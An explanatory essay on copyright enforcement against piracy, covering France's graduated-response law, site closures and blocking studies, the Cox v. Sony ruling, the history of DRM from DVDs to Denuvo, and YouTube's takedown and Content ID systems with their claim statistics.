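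France created a public agency, Hadopi, to send warnings. Rights holders' agents monitored file-sharing networks and reported internet addresses to the agency, which emailed the subscriber, then sent a registered letter if the account was caught again within six months. After a third detection within a year, the agency could refer the case for prosecution. The subscriber risked a fine of up to €1,500 and, at first, a suspension of internet access. The original law would have let the agency cut people off for up to a year, but France's Constitutional Council ruled in June 2009 that only a judge could do that. The first emails went out in October 2010.

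Danaher and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared iTunes sales in France with sales in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. French sales rose by 22.5% for songs and 25% for albums relative to the other countries. The rise was larger in heavily pirated genres, such as rap, than in rarely pirated ones, such as classical music and jazz, as one would expect if former pirates were buying. But it began in the spring of 2009, when the French were debating the law and searching for news about it, about a year and a half before the agency sent any warnings. The study is therefore better evidence of the effect of publicity than of the letters. Its estimates also depend on the assumption that French iTunes sales would otherwise have grown in step with sales in the other countries.

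Other researchers asked French internet users directly and found that the law had little or no effect. In a first evaluation, Dejean, Pénard and Suire (2010) surveyed about 2,000 people in Brittany in late 2009. Of those who had used peer-to-peer networks, 15% had stopped, but two-thirds of these had moved to illegal streaming or to websites that stored files for download, neither of which the law covered. Monitoring only peer-to-peer networks would therefore have shown 15% compliance when only 5% had given up piracy. The overall number of pirates had risen slightly.

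Arnold and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, surveyed people in France after the warnings had begun. People who thought they were likely to get caught were no less likely to pirate, and pirated no less, than people who thought they were safe. Some of those who knew more about the law and about alternatives had moved to unmonitored channels. Because the study compares people who all lived under the law, it could miss an effect the law had on everyone. The law could, for instance, have made buying music seem more normal and so raised iTunes sales without changing the behaviour of committed pirates.

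France dropped internet suspension as a penalty in 2013, after courts had ordered it only once, for fifteen days. By 2020 the agency that sent the warnings had cost the state about €82 million, while courts had imposed about €87,000 in fines, according to the French news site Next INpact. The fines were not meant to fund the agency, but their small total shows how rarely a warning led to punishment.

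American record companies and film studios made a private deal with five large internet providers, which began warning customers about copyright infringement in 2013. A customer could receive up to six warnings, and the later ones brought temporary penalties such as slower service. The partners ended the scheme in January 2017, and the film studios' trade body conceded that the scheme could not deal with determined repeat infringers.

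### Closing sites and blocking them

While warning schemes concentrated on peer-to-peer networks, many copiers had moved to websites that streamed films or stored them for download. On 19 January 2012 American prosecutors shut down Megaupload, one of the largest file-storage sites, and had its founder, Kim Dotcom, arrested in New Zealand. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) studied two major studios' digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. Megaupload closed everywhere on the same day, but sales rose most in the countries where it had been most popular. They estimated that the two studios' digital revenue was 6.5% to 8.5% higher over the next 18 weeks than it would have been without the shutdown.

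Cinema takings give a less favourable picture. In *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017) compared films that had been available on Megaupload with films that had not. The closure increased takings for films that opened in a large number of cinemas, but reduced them for the average film. They suggest that pirates had been recommending smaller films to people who then bought tickets. This is compatible with the gain in digital sales, because the people who pay to watch a film at home may not be the same people who hear about it and go to a cinema.

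German police closed kino.to, the country's leading site for pirated films, in June 2011. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tracked the web browsing of individual Germans before and after the closure. An earlier version of their paper reported that the site's users watched 30% less pirated video over the next four weeks, while their use of licensed services rose by only 2.5%. Piracy soon recovered, with the audience now spread across several smaller sites, so a second raid on a single site would have achieved less. German viewers also had few good licensed services, as Netflix did not open there until 2014.

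Blocking leaves a site online, but internet providers stop their customers from reaching it. British courts began ordering such blocks in 2011 at the request of film studios and record companies. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher and colleagues, 2020) used individual browsing records to study three rounds of blocks, comparing people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had visited them rarely or never.

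In 2012 providers blocked one site, The Pirate Bay. Its users moved to other pirate sites or to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide from the provider which sites a customer visits, and did not use legal services more than before. After providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 sites in 2014, affected users pirated less and used legal subscription services more, by 7% to 12% after the 2014 round. In an earlier paper on that round, *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), Danaher, Smith and Telang estimated that visits to the blocked sites fell by 90% and total piracy among affected users by 22%. Judging a block only by traffic to the blocked sites would therefore overstate its effect on piracy.

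A likely reason for the difference is how hard it was to find a replacement. Users who lost only The Pirate Bay could go to another site they already knew, but users who lost most of the well-known sites at once had to search for an obscure one, set up a VPN or pay for legal access. Legal services were also improving, so a block in 2014 left people with better alternatives than a block in 2012. In *Baywatch*, Poort and colleagues (2014) found no lasting fall in the number of illegal downloaders after Dutch courts ordered providers to block The Pirate Bay, which fits the British result for a single site.

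Danaher, Smith and Telang did much of this work at a Carnegie Mellon University centre that received money from the film studios' trade body. The null result for The Pirate Bay is evidence against a simple bias towards the studios, but an independently funded replication would make the findings for the larger blocks more convincing.

American rights holders had also asked Congress to pass bills with blocking powers. Large websites blacked out their pages in protest on 18 January 2012, the day before the raid on Megaupload. Congress shelved the bills within days, and the record companies kept using the courts.

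### Cox v. Sony and the test of intent

Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had not joined the private warning scheme. In 2018, in a case brought by the music company BMG, the federal appeals court in Virginia ruled that Cox had no safe harbour because it had not reasonably carried out a policy of terminating repeat infringers. That ruling left Cox especially exposed, and Sony and other music companies sued it the same year over copying in 2013 and 2014. They relied on 163,148 notices that their monitoring firm had sent.

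Their evidence included a message from a Cox manager in charge of piracy complaints, who told his team to "F the DMCA", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. In 2019 a jury awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work. In 2024 the appeals court rejected vicarious liability and ordered a new trial on damages. It upheld the verdict of contributory infringement, reasoning that Cox knew which accounts were infringing and kept them open to avoid losing revenue.

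On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the remaining finding of liability against Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a company does not become an infringer by "merely providing a service to the general public" knowing that some people will misuse it. Rights holders can now prove intent only by showing that a company encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, and Cox had done neither. Its warnings and suspensions had discouraged copying, and internet access has many lawful uses.

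Before this ruling, appeals courts had for more than fifty years also imposed liability on anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Ninth Circuit applied that standard to Napster. A service like Napster would still be at risk of liability today, because the Supreme Court left vicarious liability unchanged and a judge might find that the service's promotion encouraged infringement. But a copyright owner could no longer win on contributory infringement just by showing that the service knew about specific infringing files and left them available.

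Ochoa thinks the majority overlooked a difference between selling a product and running a service. Sony sold its recorders and had nothing more to do with the buyers, while Cox dealt with its customers every month and could learn which accounts were infringing. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, but she found the evidence against Cox too weak even for that, because Cox could not tell from notices about a shared account who was copying.

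Sotomayor also warned that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions. Ochoa expects websites that store users' files to keep removing material on request, because they can still face direct and vicarious liability and the safe harbour protects them against both. Internet providers that only carry traffic face much less risk of liability and now have little legal reason to keep acting on notices, though nobody yet knows whether they will stop.

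In light of the Cox ruling, the justices on 6 April set aside an appeals court's decision against Grande, another internet provider, and told that court to reconsider. The Congressional Research Service expects the new test to protect other companies whose tools some customers use to infringe, including AI companies, unless Congress writes a different rule. Ochoa doubts that Congress will agree on one.

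## Copy protection on music, films and games

Lawsuits and website blocks target copies that are already on the internet. Record companies, film studios and game publishers also tried to prevent copying by selling works that a buyer could play but not duplicate. Film studios had used Macrovision's signal for this on cassettes. Digital files made it possible to use encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

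Encryption normally protects a message between two people from a third. When a studio sells an encrypted film, the buyer must be able to watch it but not copy it. The buyer's player has to contain the key to play the film. A manufacturer can hide the key in a chip or in tangled software, but it has still given the key to millions of people, some of them skilled and patient. Only one of them has to unlock the film, because that person can then supply copies to everyone else. If five million people buy a film and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it, the chance that nobody succeeds is 0.999999^5,000,000, or about 0.7%.

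### The forecast of 2002

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two colleagues, all Microsoft engineers but not speaking for the company, worked out the consequences of three assumptions about copying. They assumed that some buyers would always manage to get a copyable version of anything sold to the mass market, that people would copy what interested them, and that fast connections would link these people. They used "darknet" to mean every channel through which people share copies, from file-sharing networks to friends who swap discs.

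They therefore forecast that no lock would keep popular works off the darknet. Most locks were vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere", meaning that once one person broke a lock, others could break it on every device of the same type. They expected a law requiring players to look for hidden marks in music or films to fail too. Sellers would probably earn more from unprotected files than from protected ones, since a locked song was worth less to a customer than the free copy. Sellers had to compete "on the darknet's own terms", which meant convenience and low cost.

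The engineers also expected lawsuits to hurt networks that let strangers search each other's files, and thought sharing might retreat to groups of friends. Courts did shut down the best-known companies, but BitTorrent and pirate websites still let strangers share files.

Weak copy protection can still be worth having if unprotected copies spread slowly, so its value depends on how long it delays copying as well as on whether somebody breaks it.

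### Digital audio recorders and the 1992 act

Congress had already written one form of copy protection into law. Sony introduced Digital Audio Tape (DAT) in 1987 as a possible successor to the cassette. Music on a cassette lost quality each time someone copied it, but a digital copy of a digital copy sounds as good as the original. Record companies resisted the format, and in 1990 the songwriter Sammy Cahn and several music publishers sued Sony. The music and electronics industries then agreed on a compromise, which Congress passed as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

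The act required every digital audio recorder sold to consumers to let its owner copy an original but not copy the copy. Manufacturers and importers paid a levy of 2% of the wholesale price of each recorder and 3% on blank digital tapes and discs. The money went to record companies, performers, songwriters and music publishers. In return, the act protected the makers from lawsuits, and it also protected people who copied music at home.

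Manufacturers complied, but Rosenblatt and Singer judge that the restrictions and levies on CD recording had "virtually no impact on the industry". Few consumers bought DAT recorders, which were used mainly in recording studios, and the recordable CDs that the act covered never became popular. The levy raised a few million dollars a year at its peak, while American music sales reached $14.6 billion in 1999.

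The act did little to control digital copying because it excluded computer hard drives. In October 1998 the RIAA sued Diamond Multimedia for leaving the copy limits out of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, and for not paying the levy. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Diamond in June 1999, the month Napster launched. The judges decided that the Rio did not meet the act's definition of a digital audio recorder because it copied songs from a computer's hard drive, which holds much besides music. The same reasoning exempted the iPod, and the copy limits never faced a serious attack.

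### A failed music standard and a successful disc

While the Rio case was in court, record companies sought an agreement to build copy protection into portable players. In December 1998 they launched the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), which grew to include about 200 music, electronics and computer companies. The group planned to put an inaudible watermark in new recordings so that players could detect it and refuse unauthorised copies.

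In September 2000 SDMI offered up to $10,000 to anyone who could remove the watermarks it was considering. Within weeks a team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, reported that it had defeated all four. When the researchers prepared to publish in April 2001, SDMI warned that they might be breaking the new law against tampering with copy protection. They withdrew the paper, went to court, and presented it that August after the music industry said it would not sue. By then SDMI had suspended its work without choosing a watermark for players to detect.

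SDMI's copy protection failed before it reached the shops. Biddle and colleagues thought it was also a bad product, because a player that checks for watermarks is less useful than a rival that doesn't. No manufacturer would want to build a player that checks unless the law made its competitors do the same. Senator Ernest Hollings proposed such a law in 2002, but Congress never passed it.

Film studios had an easier task because they could build copy protection into a new format before anyone owned a player. They encrypted their DVDs, and manufacturers could get the keys only by signing a licence that banned features the studios did not want, such as disc copying. American shops began selling DVD players in March 1997. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which removed the encryption, appeared on the internet. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, had helped to create it. The encryption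 had lasted about two and a half years, and the studios could not replace it without making millions of players useless.

The failure cost them little at first. In 2002 film files were still so large that only determined people downloaded a film instead of renting it for a few dollars. DVD sales kept growing until the mid-2000s. Customers also put up with copy protection they seldom noticed, but they had rejected DivX, a rival disc that stopped working 48 hours after the first viewing unless the customer paid again. Its backers abandoned it in 1999.

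### The ban on circumvention

The DMCA of 1998 forbids people to bypass a digital lock that controls access to a work, such as the encryption on a DVD. It also forbids them to make or distribute tools for bypassing locks, whether the locks control access or only copying. An individual may bypass a lock that controls only copying, which leaves some room for fair use, but few people can do so without a tool that nobody may sell them. Companies can claim $200 to $2,500 for each violation without proving loss. Someone who wilfully breaks the law for profit risks up to five years in prison for a first offence.

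Congress wrote permanent exceptions into the act for purposes such as encryption research, security testing, law enforcement and making one program work with another. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can add temporary exemptions. These have covered film teachers who need clips for class, phone owners who want to install their own software and farmers who repair their own tractors. In 2012 the Librarian stopped exempting people who unlocked newly bought phones to use them on another network, and in 2014 Congress passed a law to restore the exemption. The temporary exemptions let people bypass a lock but not sell tools for bypassing it, so a farmer may be allowed to open a tractor's software but have no lawful product for the job.

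The ban did little to stop the spread of DeCSS. In August 2000 federal judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the hacker magazine *2600* not to post the program or link to sites that did. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001, but the program had already spread across websites and newsgroups, and people had printed its code on T-shirts. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

The ban was much more effective against companies with something to lose. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, lost in court in February 2004 and closed that August. In 2009 a judge stopped RealNetworks, a well-known software company, from selling a program that saved DVDs to a hard drive, even though the program added new protection to each copy. RealNetworks later paid $4.5 million towards the studios' legal costs.

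These cases made the studios' licence practically the only safe way to sell a DVD player in the United States, so the studios could control features that had little to do with piracy. Region codes, for example, stopped a disc bought in London from playing on a standard American machine. Companies in other industries tried to use the ban in the same way. Lexmark sued over a chip that let other companies' cartridges work in its printers, and Chamberlain sued over a rival's remote control for its garage door openers. Appeals courts ruled against both in 2004.

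### The end of locks on music

Record companies could not switch to a new format as the film studios had, because customers already owned hundreds of millions of CDs and the machines to play them. Any copy-protected CD had to work on existing players. Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, chose software that installed itself when a buyer put the disc into a Windows computer. On 31 October 2005 Mark Russinovich, a security expert, reported that one of these programs, XCP, hid itself from the computer's owner using a method typical of malicious software. Within two weeks, criminals were using XCP to hide their own programs.

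Sony BMG had put its XCP copy-protection software on 52 titles and shipped about 4.7 million discs, of which customers had bought about 2.1 million. It recalled the discs, and in a lawsuit settlement it offered buyers replacements, cash and free downloads. It also paid American states more than $5 million and agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to pay up to $150 to each customer whose computer the software had damaged. XCP had no effect on people who downloaded the albums illegally, so it harmed only people who had bought the discs.

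Copy protection on downloads lasted longer because Apple made it convenient to use. When Apple opened its iTunes Music Store in 2003, the major labels insisted on copy protection. Earlier licensed shops had sold protected files that did not play on an iPod, while Apple's files transferred to one easily. Customers bought about two billion protected songs by early 2007. Biddle and colleagues had underestimated how many people would pay for a protected file if the protection rarely got in their way.

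The locks also gave Apple power over the labels. Songs from its shop played only on its own devices and software, so customers with large collections had a reason to keep buying iPods, and rival shops could not sell locked songs that played on iPods. Apple came to control more than 80% of online music sales (Zhang, 2014, *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*). In February 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, publicly asked the labels to stop requiring locks, noting that they sold about ten times as many songs on CDs, which mostly had no lock, as online.

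EMI, the smallest of the four major labels, agreed to sell music without locks in April 2007. Barney Wragg, then in charge of its digital business, told Zhang that the locks were a nuisance to customers and that none of them could stop flagrant piracy. Wragg said the other labels then stopped inviting him to industry meetings. But those labels put part of their catalogues on Amazon without locks later that year, and by April 2009 they had also removed the locks on iTunes, as the Microsoft engineers had advised in 2002.

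### What locks did to sales

EMI removed copy protection two years before the other labels, which allowed Zhang to measure its effect on sales. Zhang compared monthly sales of EMI's albums with those of Sony, Universal and Warner before and after April 2007, using 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before 2007. EMI's digital sales had not been rising relative to the others' before then, which makes it more likely that removing copy protection caused any difference afterwards.

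Digital sales of EMI's albums rose by about 10% relative to the others, with estimates between 8% and 13% depending on what Zhang controlled for. Albums that had been selling poorly gained most, by 30% in the 2014 draft and 40% in the journal version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, while the best-selling albums did not gain.

Zhang's explanation is that people discover unfamiliar music when friends share it, whereas everyone has already heard the hits. One test used artists, such as Al Green, who had released albums with both EMI and another label. When EMI removed its locks, these artists' less popular albums on the other label also sold better, although those albums were still locked. This result also helps to separate the effect of removing the locks from the effects of other changes to EMI's songs. The unlocked songs on iTunes had better sound and at first cost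 $1.29 instead of 99 cents, which may have affected their sales, but the other label's albums had not changed.

The 10% figure is an average across albums, in which an obscure jazz record counts as much as a hit, so it does not mean that total revenue rose by 10%. Nearly half the albums in the sample had sold fewer than 50,000 copies in their first three years, and together they made up only 2% of total sales. A 40% increase in that group would add less than 1% to the total. Wragg recalled that EMI's overall digital sales rose by about 10%, but digital sales were growing across the industry at the time. The study is stronger evidence that the locks had not been protecting the labels' income than that removing them greatly increased it.

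*Removal of restrictions can decrease music piracy* (2011) describes a mathematical model by Dinah Vernik, Devavrat Purohit and Preyas Desai in which removing copy protection can reduce piracy. Copy protection makes copying harder, but it also inconveniences honest customers, while people who download illegally get a file with no restrictions. Without copy protection, legal downloads become more useful and compete harder with CDs, which lowers prices and leads some pirates to buy music instead. The model doesn't estimate how often this happens.

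Computer games are different because a new game earns much of its money within weeks. Many publishers use Denuvo, Austrian software that makes PC games harder to alter and copy. William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Pirates broke the protection on some within days and on others only after months. Heise's *Games* reports that Volckmann found nothing that predicted which games would be cracked early, including price and user ratings. Volckmann could therefore treat the timing as random and compare the revenue of cracked and uncracked games.

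A game whose Denuvo copy protection is cracked in its release week earns about 20% less in total than it would have with the protection intact, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The loss is 5% if the crack appears after six weeks and close to zero if it appears after twelve. Volckmann, whose study the article describes, concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. TechSpot reports that Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix already remove it some months after launch.

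These estimates leave out what publishers pay for Denuvo. They also leave out sales lost to customers who refuse to buy any game that uses it, because Volckmann compared protected games only with each other. A study described in RSM's *Studie*, from the Rotterdam School of Management, suggested that players rate such games lower. Even so, Volckmann's results show how copy protection that is certain to fail can pay for itself, as the 2002 paper had allowed in principle.

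Denuvo may no longer provide that delay. Schneier (2017) noted one very fast failure in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, and in early 2026 new techniques let pirates crack protected games on their release day. Fontana (2026), in *Denuvo cracked*, reported that by April pirates were said to have broken the protection on practically all single-player games. In September Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 under the 1998 ban, over 26 games. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, expects the company to demand identifying information from Reddit, Discord and Valve, which runs Steam. The cracker promised to do it again, according to GamesRadar+'s *Facing lawsuit from Denuvo, pirate who cracked the anti-piracy tool*. Another group shut down after the lawsuit, but cracks kept appearing, as Tagliaferri reported two weeks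 later in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*.

### Where locks still hold

Streaming companies have kept their copy protection because they never hand over a finished copy. When a subscriber plays a film, the app asks the company's server for permission and a key. The server can refuse a device it does not recognise as secure, or send it only a low-quality picture. If someone finds a weakness, the company can change the keys and require everyone to update the app, whereas the studios could not change DVDs they had already sold.

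These locks prevent ordinary subscribers from saving films or passing them on. Most subscribers hardly notice, since they are paying to watch and not to own. Even these locks do not keep films off the darknet, and pirate sites often offer a new series within hours of its release. Biddle and colleagues were right that legal services would have to win on convenience and price. They also expected strong locks to drive customers away, which happened with songs people bought to keep but much less with subscriptions.

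Console makers also keep control of the device. Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo design the hardware, write its operating system and approve each game, and the console runs only programs that carry the maker's digital signature. They can ban altered consoles from their online services, as Microsoft reportedly did to as many as a million Xbox 360s in November 2009. Microsoft's next console, the Xbox One, went more than ten years without a widely used way to play pirated games.

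In 2018 researchers published a flaw in a chip inside early models of the Nintendo Switch that no software update could repair. Nintendo corrected the chip in later consoles but could not change those it had already sold. It then relied on the law against people who sold devices for playing pirated games, and in 2022 an American court sentenced one of them, Gary Bowser, to 40 months in prison.

Games that run partly on the publisher's computers are safer still, because a copied file does not contain the whole game. This may be why the reports about Denuvo in 2026 concerned single-player games. But customers lose what they bought if the company turns off its server. When Yahoo closed its music shop in 2008, it shut down the servers that authorised its locked songs, so customers could no longer move them to a new computer. Yahoo had to offer compensation.

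## YouTube: takedown notices and automatic matching

YouTube let anyone upload a video, whereas streaming companies and console makers decide what goes on their servers. Three former PayPal employees founded it in February 2005. One of its first hits was "Lazy Sunday", a comedy rap from NBC's *Saturday Night Live*, which several users posted without permission that December. Rosenblatt and Singer report that the clip drew more than seven million views, and that YouTube carried almost half of all internet video traffic by November 2006, when Google bought it for $1.65 billion.

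YouTube started with the statutory safe harbour of the 1998 DMCA, whereas Sony and Napster had to find out in court what the law required of them. YouTube's dispute with rights holders was therefore over how much a service had to do to stay protected.

### A takedown notice from start to finish

A composer who finds her music in a stranger's video can send YouTube a takedown notice without hiring a lawyer or registering the work, though she would have to register an American work before suing. She must identify the music and the video, sign the notice, give her contact details and state that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. She swears under penalty of perjury only that she is authorised to act for the copyright owner.

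YouTube must then remove the video. The statute sets no deadline, but the U.S. Copyright Office says larger services will generally have to act faster than small ones. YouTube is not liable to the uploader if it removes a lawful video in good faith and follows the procedure, but it may lose the safe harbour if it leaves an unlawful one online. A cautious service will therefore remove almost anything that a properly completed notice identifies.

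An uploader who sends a counter-notice must give his name and address, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and swear under penalty of perjury that he believes the removal was a mistake. He therefore takes a greater legal risk than the composer who requested the removal. The video then goes back up unless she sues him.

YouTube checks counter-notices before passing them on. In the second half of 2023 it forwarded 21% of them and rejected 76% because they were incomplete or did not explain why the uploader had the right to use the work. YouTube gives the example of an uploader who wrote that he had credited the copyright owner, which did not give him permission.

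Each valid removal also puts a "strike" on the uploader's channel. The DMCA requires services to close the accounts of "repeat infringers" but does not define the term, and the industry borrowed the three-strike limit from baseball. YouTube may close a channel that collects three strikes within 90 days, so people who earn a living from their videos risk losing the whole channel.

The composer's notice covers only the copy she has found. If someone else uploads the same music the next day, she has to send another notice, because the DMCA does not require a service to look for infringement.

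### Notices by the billion

Congress designed this procedure for notices written and read by people. Rights holders soon hired firms whose software searches for copies and sends notices automatically. Google's search engine accepts similar requests to remove links. It received 250,000 requests in one year about fifteen years ago and more than five billion in 2025, according to *A DMCA “Bot War”* on TorrentFreak, a news site that covers piracy. Many of the requests concerned pages that Google had never indexed.

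Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield checked the accuracy of such notices in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They drew a random sample of more than 1,800 requests from about 108 million that an archive had collected over six months, most of them automated requests to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sample, the targeted material plainly was not the work named in the request, which suggests about 4.5 million such errors among the 108 million. More than a quarter of the sample raised other doubts, such as a possible fair use or a description too vague to act on.

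The 4.2% figure is more reliable, because anyone comparing the two works could see the mistake, while the other doubts called for legal judgment. Neither figure describes every service. Many of the service operators the researchers interviewed still received few notices and had employees read each one. The operators said users hardly ever sent counter-notices, so counter-notices were a poor measure of the number of mistakes.

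A sender who knowingly makes a false claim in a takedown notice must pay the damages it causes, but it is hard to prove that the sender knew the claim was false. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video in which Stephanie Lenz's toddler danced to a Prince song. Lenz sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2015 that a sender must consider fair use before demanding removal. The court also held that the sender needs only an honest belief that the use is not fair, even if that belief is unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018.

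YouTube's public form, which anyone can use to request a removal, attracts more deliberate abuse than its other copyright tools. In the second half of 2023, reviewers at YouTube rejected 6.2% of the requests made through the form as likely false claims of ownership. Some senders were trying to remove a competitor's videos, and others wanted to suppress criticism.

### Viacom v. YouTube

In early 2007 Viacom, the owner of MTV, Paramount Pictures and Comedy Central, sent YouTube takedown notices for about 100,000 videos, and YouTube had removed them by the next business day. On 13 March Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over the limits of the takedown procedure. The Premier League, England's top football competition, and several music publishers brought a parallel case. Together the plaintiffs listed about 79,000 clips as infringing.

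Viacom did not dispute that YouTube acted on notices, but argued that YouTube had known the site was full of infringing clips and had welcomed them because they attracted viewers. Emails from 2005 supported this by showing that YouTube's founders had decided to remove whole films and full television episodes but leave up music videos, news, sport and comedy clips, since removing those might reduce traffic.

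Judge Louis Stanton ruled for YouTube in June 2010. He accepted that a jury could find that the company had welcomed infringement in general, but held that only knowledge of particular infringing items could disqualify it from the safe harbour. The appeals court in New York largely agreed. Cabranes (2012), in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc*, reasoned that the statute requires a service to remove "the material" once it knows about it, which is possible only if the service knows which material to remove.

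The DMCA also withdraws protection from a service that ignores "red flags", meaning facts that make infringement apparent. Viacom argued that a general awareness of piracy should count as a red flag, since otherwise the provision would add nothing to the rule on actual knowledge. Cabranes answered that the rules still differ, because a service has actual knowledge if it really believed a particular clip was infringing, and red-flag knowledge if it knew facts about that clip that would have made the infringement obvious to a reasonable person. The court sent the case back to Stanton because a jury might find that YouTube knew about some of the clips in the lawsuit.

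Neither side could show which clips YouTube had known were infringing. Viacom admitted this but argued that YouTube had to prove, for each clip, that it had not known, because it was claiming the safe harbour. Stanton (2013) called this argument "extravagant" in *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube, Inc*, because Congress had put the burden of finding infringements on copyright owners. Viacom also cited a memo in which Jawed Karim, a YouTube founder, wrote that infringing clips of well-known shows could still be found on the site. Karim had not identified the clips, and YouTube would have had to look through more than 450 to find them. Stanton held that the DMCA excused YouTube from that search.

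Viacom appealed again, but the companies announced in March 2014 that they had settled, without disclosing the terms. Rosenblatt and Singer treat the 2013 ruling as the point when American law on user uploads stopped changing, eight years after YouTube's launch. The ruling left services free to wait for notices, even if they suspected widespread infringement.

### Why YouTube built a filter anyway

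YouTube had already gone beyond responding to takedown notices before the lawsuit. In September 2006, weeks before Google agreed to buy the company, Warner Music signed a contract to supply its catalogue for fingerprinting. When a user's video contained a Warner song, YouTube could show advertisements matched to the music and share the money with Warner. These advertisements earned more than untargeted ones. YouTube launched its own matching system, later named Content ID, in October 2007.

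No court had ordered YouTube to match uploads automatically, and the DMCA did not require it. The act does require services to accommodate "standard technical measures" for identifying works, but only measures that copyright owners and services have developed by broad consensus, and the two sides have never agreed on any. YouTube could therefore choose who benefited from its filter. At first it filtered only for owners who had agreed to license their works and share revenue, while Viacom had to search the site and send notices. Stanton found that YouTube had done this for business reasons and that the safe harbour allowed it.

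Rosenblatt and Singer stress YouTube's commercial motive. YouTube could not fingerprint recordings it did not have, so it paid royalties partly to get the record companies' help. Viacom's lawsuit probably mattered too. YouTube launched its matching system seven months after Viacom sued, when it was unclear how the courts would interpret the safe harbour and damages could have run to hundreds of millions of dollars. If YouTube had been certain of winning, it would have had less reason to offer the studios so much.

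The contracts are also why an imperfect filter could satisfy the music industry. Napster had gone offline while trying to meet a court's demand that its filter miss nothing. YouTube's partners earned money from the copies that Content ID found, so the system was still useful to them even though each missed copy lost them some income.

### From reference file to advertising revenue

A rights holder with access to Content ID sends YouTube a reference file, such as a recording or a film. It lists the countries in which it owns the rights and chooses what happens to matching videos. YouTube adds the file's fingerprint to a database and checks every upload against it. A new song in the same style does not normally match, whether a person or an AI system made it, because its fingerprint is different.

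When the software finds a match, it places a claim on the video and applies the rights holder's choice. The rights holder can block the video, take the advertising revenue, or leave the video up and track its viewing figures. Rights holders can also combine these options. For example, they can block a film clip in France and earn money from it elsewhere. YouTube checks videos during upload and warns uploaders about likely claims, so they can cut out any matched music before publishing.

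A Content ID claim does not put a strike on the channel, but a valid removal request does, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. If the uploader disputes a claim, the claimant reviews the dispute, rather than a neutral judge. The claimant has 30 days to withdraw the claim or keep it, and if the claimant does not respond, the claim is withdrawn. If the claimant keeps it, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days to drop the claim or file a formal removal request under the DMCA. A removal request moves the dispute out of YouTube's private system and into the statutory procedure, with its strikes, counter-notices and lawsuits.

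Rights holders made 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, up 14% from the year before, according to YouTube's transparency report as summarised in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Content ID accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site, although only 7,626 rights holders had access to it and 4,454 used it. Another 295,531 people and companies sent removal requests through the public form, and 173,338 used the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for copies of a channel's videos and lets the owner decide whether to request removal.

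Rights holders chose to take the advertising revenue in more than 90% of claims. YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion through Content ID by December 2024, up from more than $9 billion two years earlier, according to YouTube. That suggests payments of about $1.5 billion a year. Rights holders made a little over four billion claims in those two years, so the average claim brought in roughly 70 cents. This figure is rough because older claims keep earning and a few popular videos probably earn most of the money, but it suggests that many claims are worth too little to dispute.

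### How many claims are wrong

YouTube does not publish an error rate, but its dispute figures allow a partial estimate. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of the roughly 6.9 million that rights holders made by hand. That comes to about 11.8 million automated claims and 78,000 manual ones. Uploaders won more than 65% of disputes, so claimants lost about 8 million claims, or roughly 0.35% of all claims. The same calculation for 2025 gives 8.7 million lost claims.

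Some of those claims may have been valid, because a claimant who misses the 30-day deadline loses automatically. The 8 million is still best read as a minimum, because the 2.19 billion claims from 2024 that nobody disputed are a much larger source of uncertainty. If 1% of them were also wrong, the total would be about 30 million, and if 5% were, it would be about 117 million.

YouTube's detailed figures for the second half of 2023 show how few people pursue a complaint:

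| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Claims made | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes by uploaders | 4,180,335 |
| Claims dropped after a dispute | 2,775,188 |
| Claims kept after a dispute | 1,405,147 |
| Appeals, including 94,343 made without a prior dispute | 179,008 |
| Claims dropped after an appeal | 97,175 |
| Videos removed after a failed appeal | 13,486 |
| Counter-notices sent after those removals | 2,996 |

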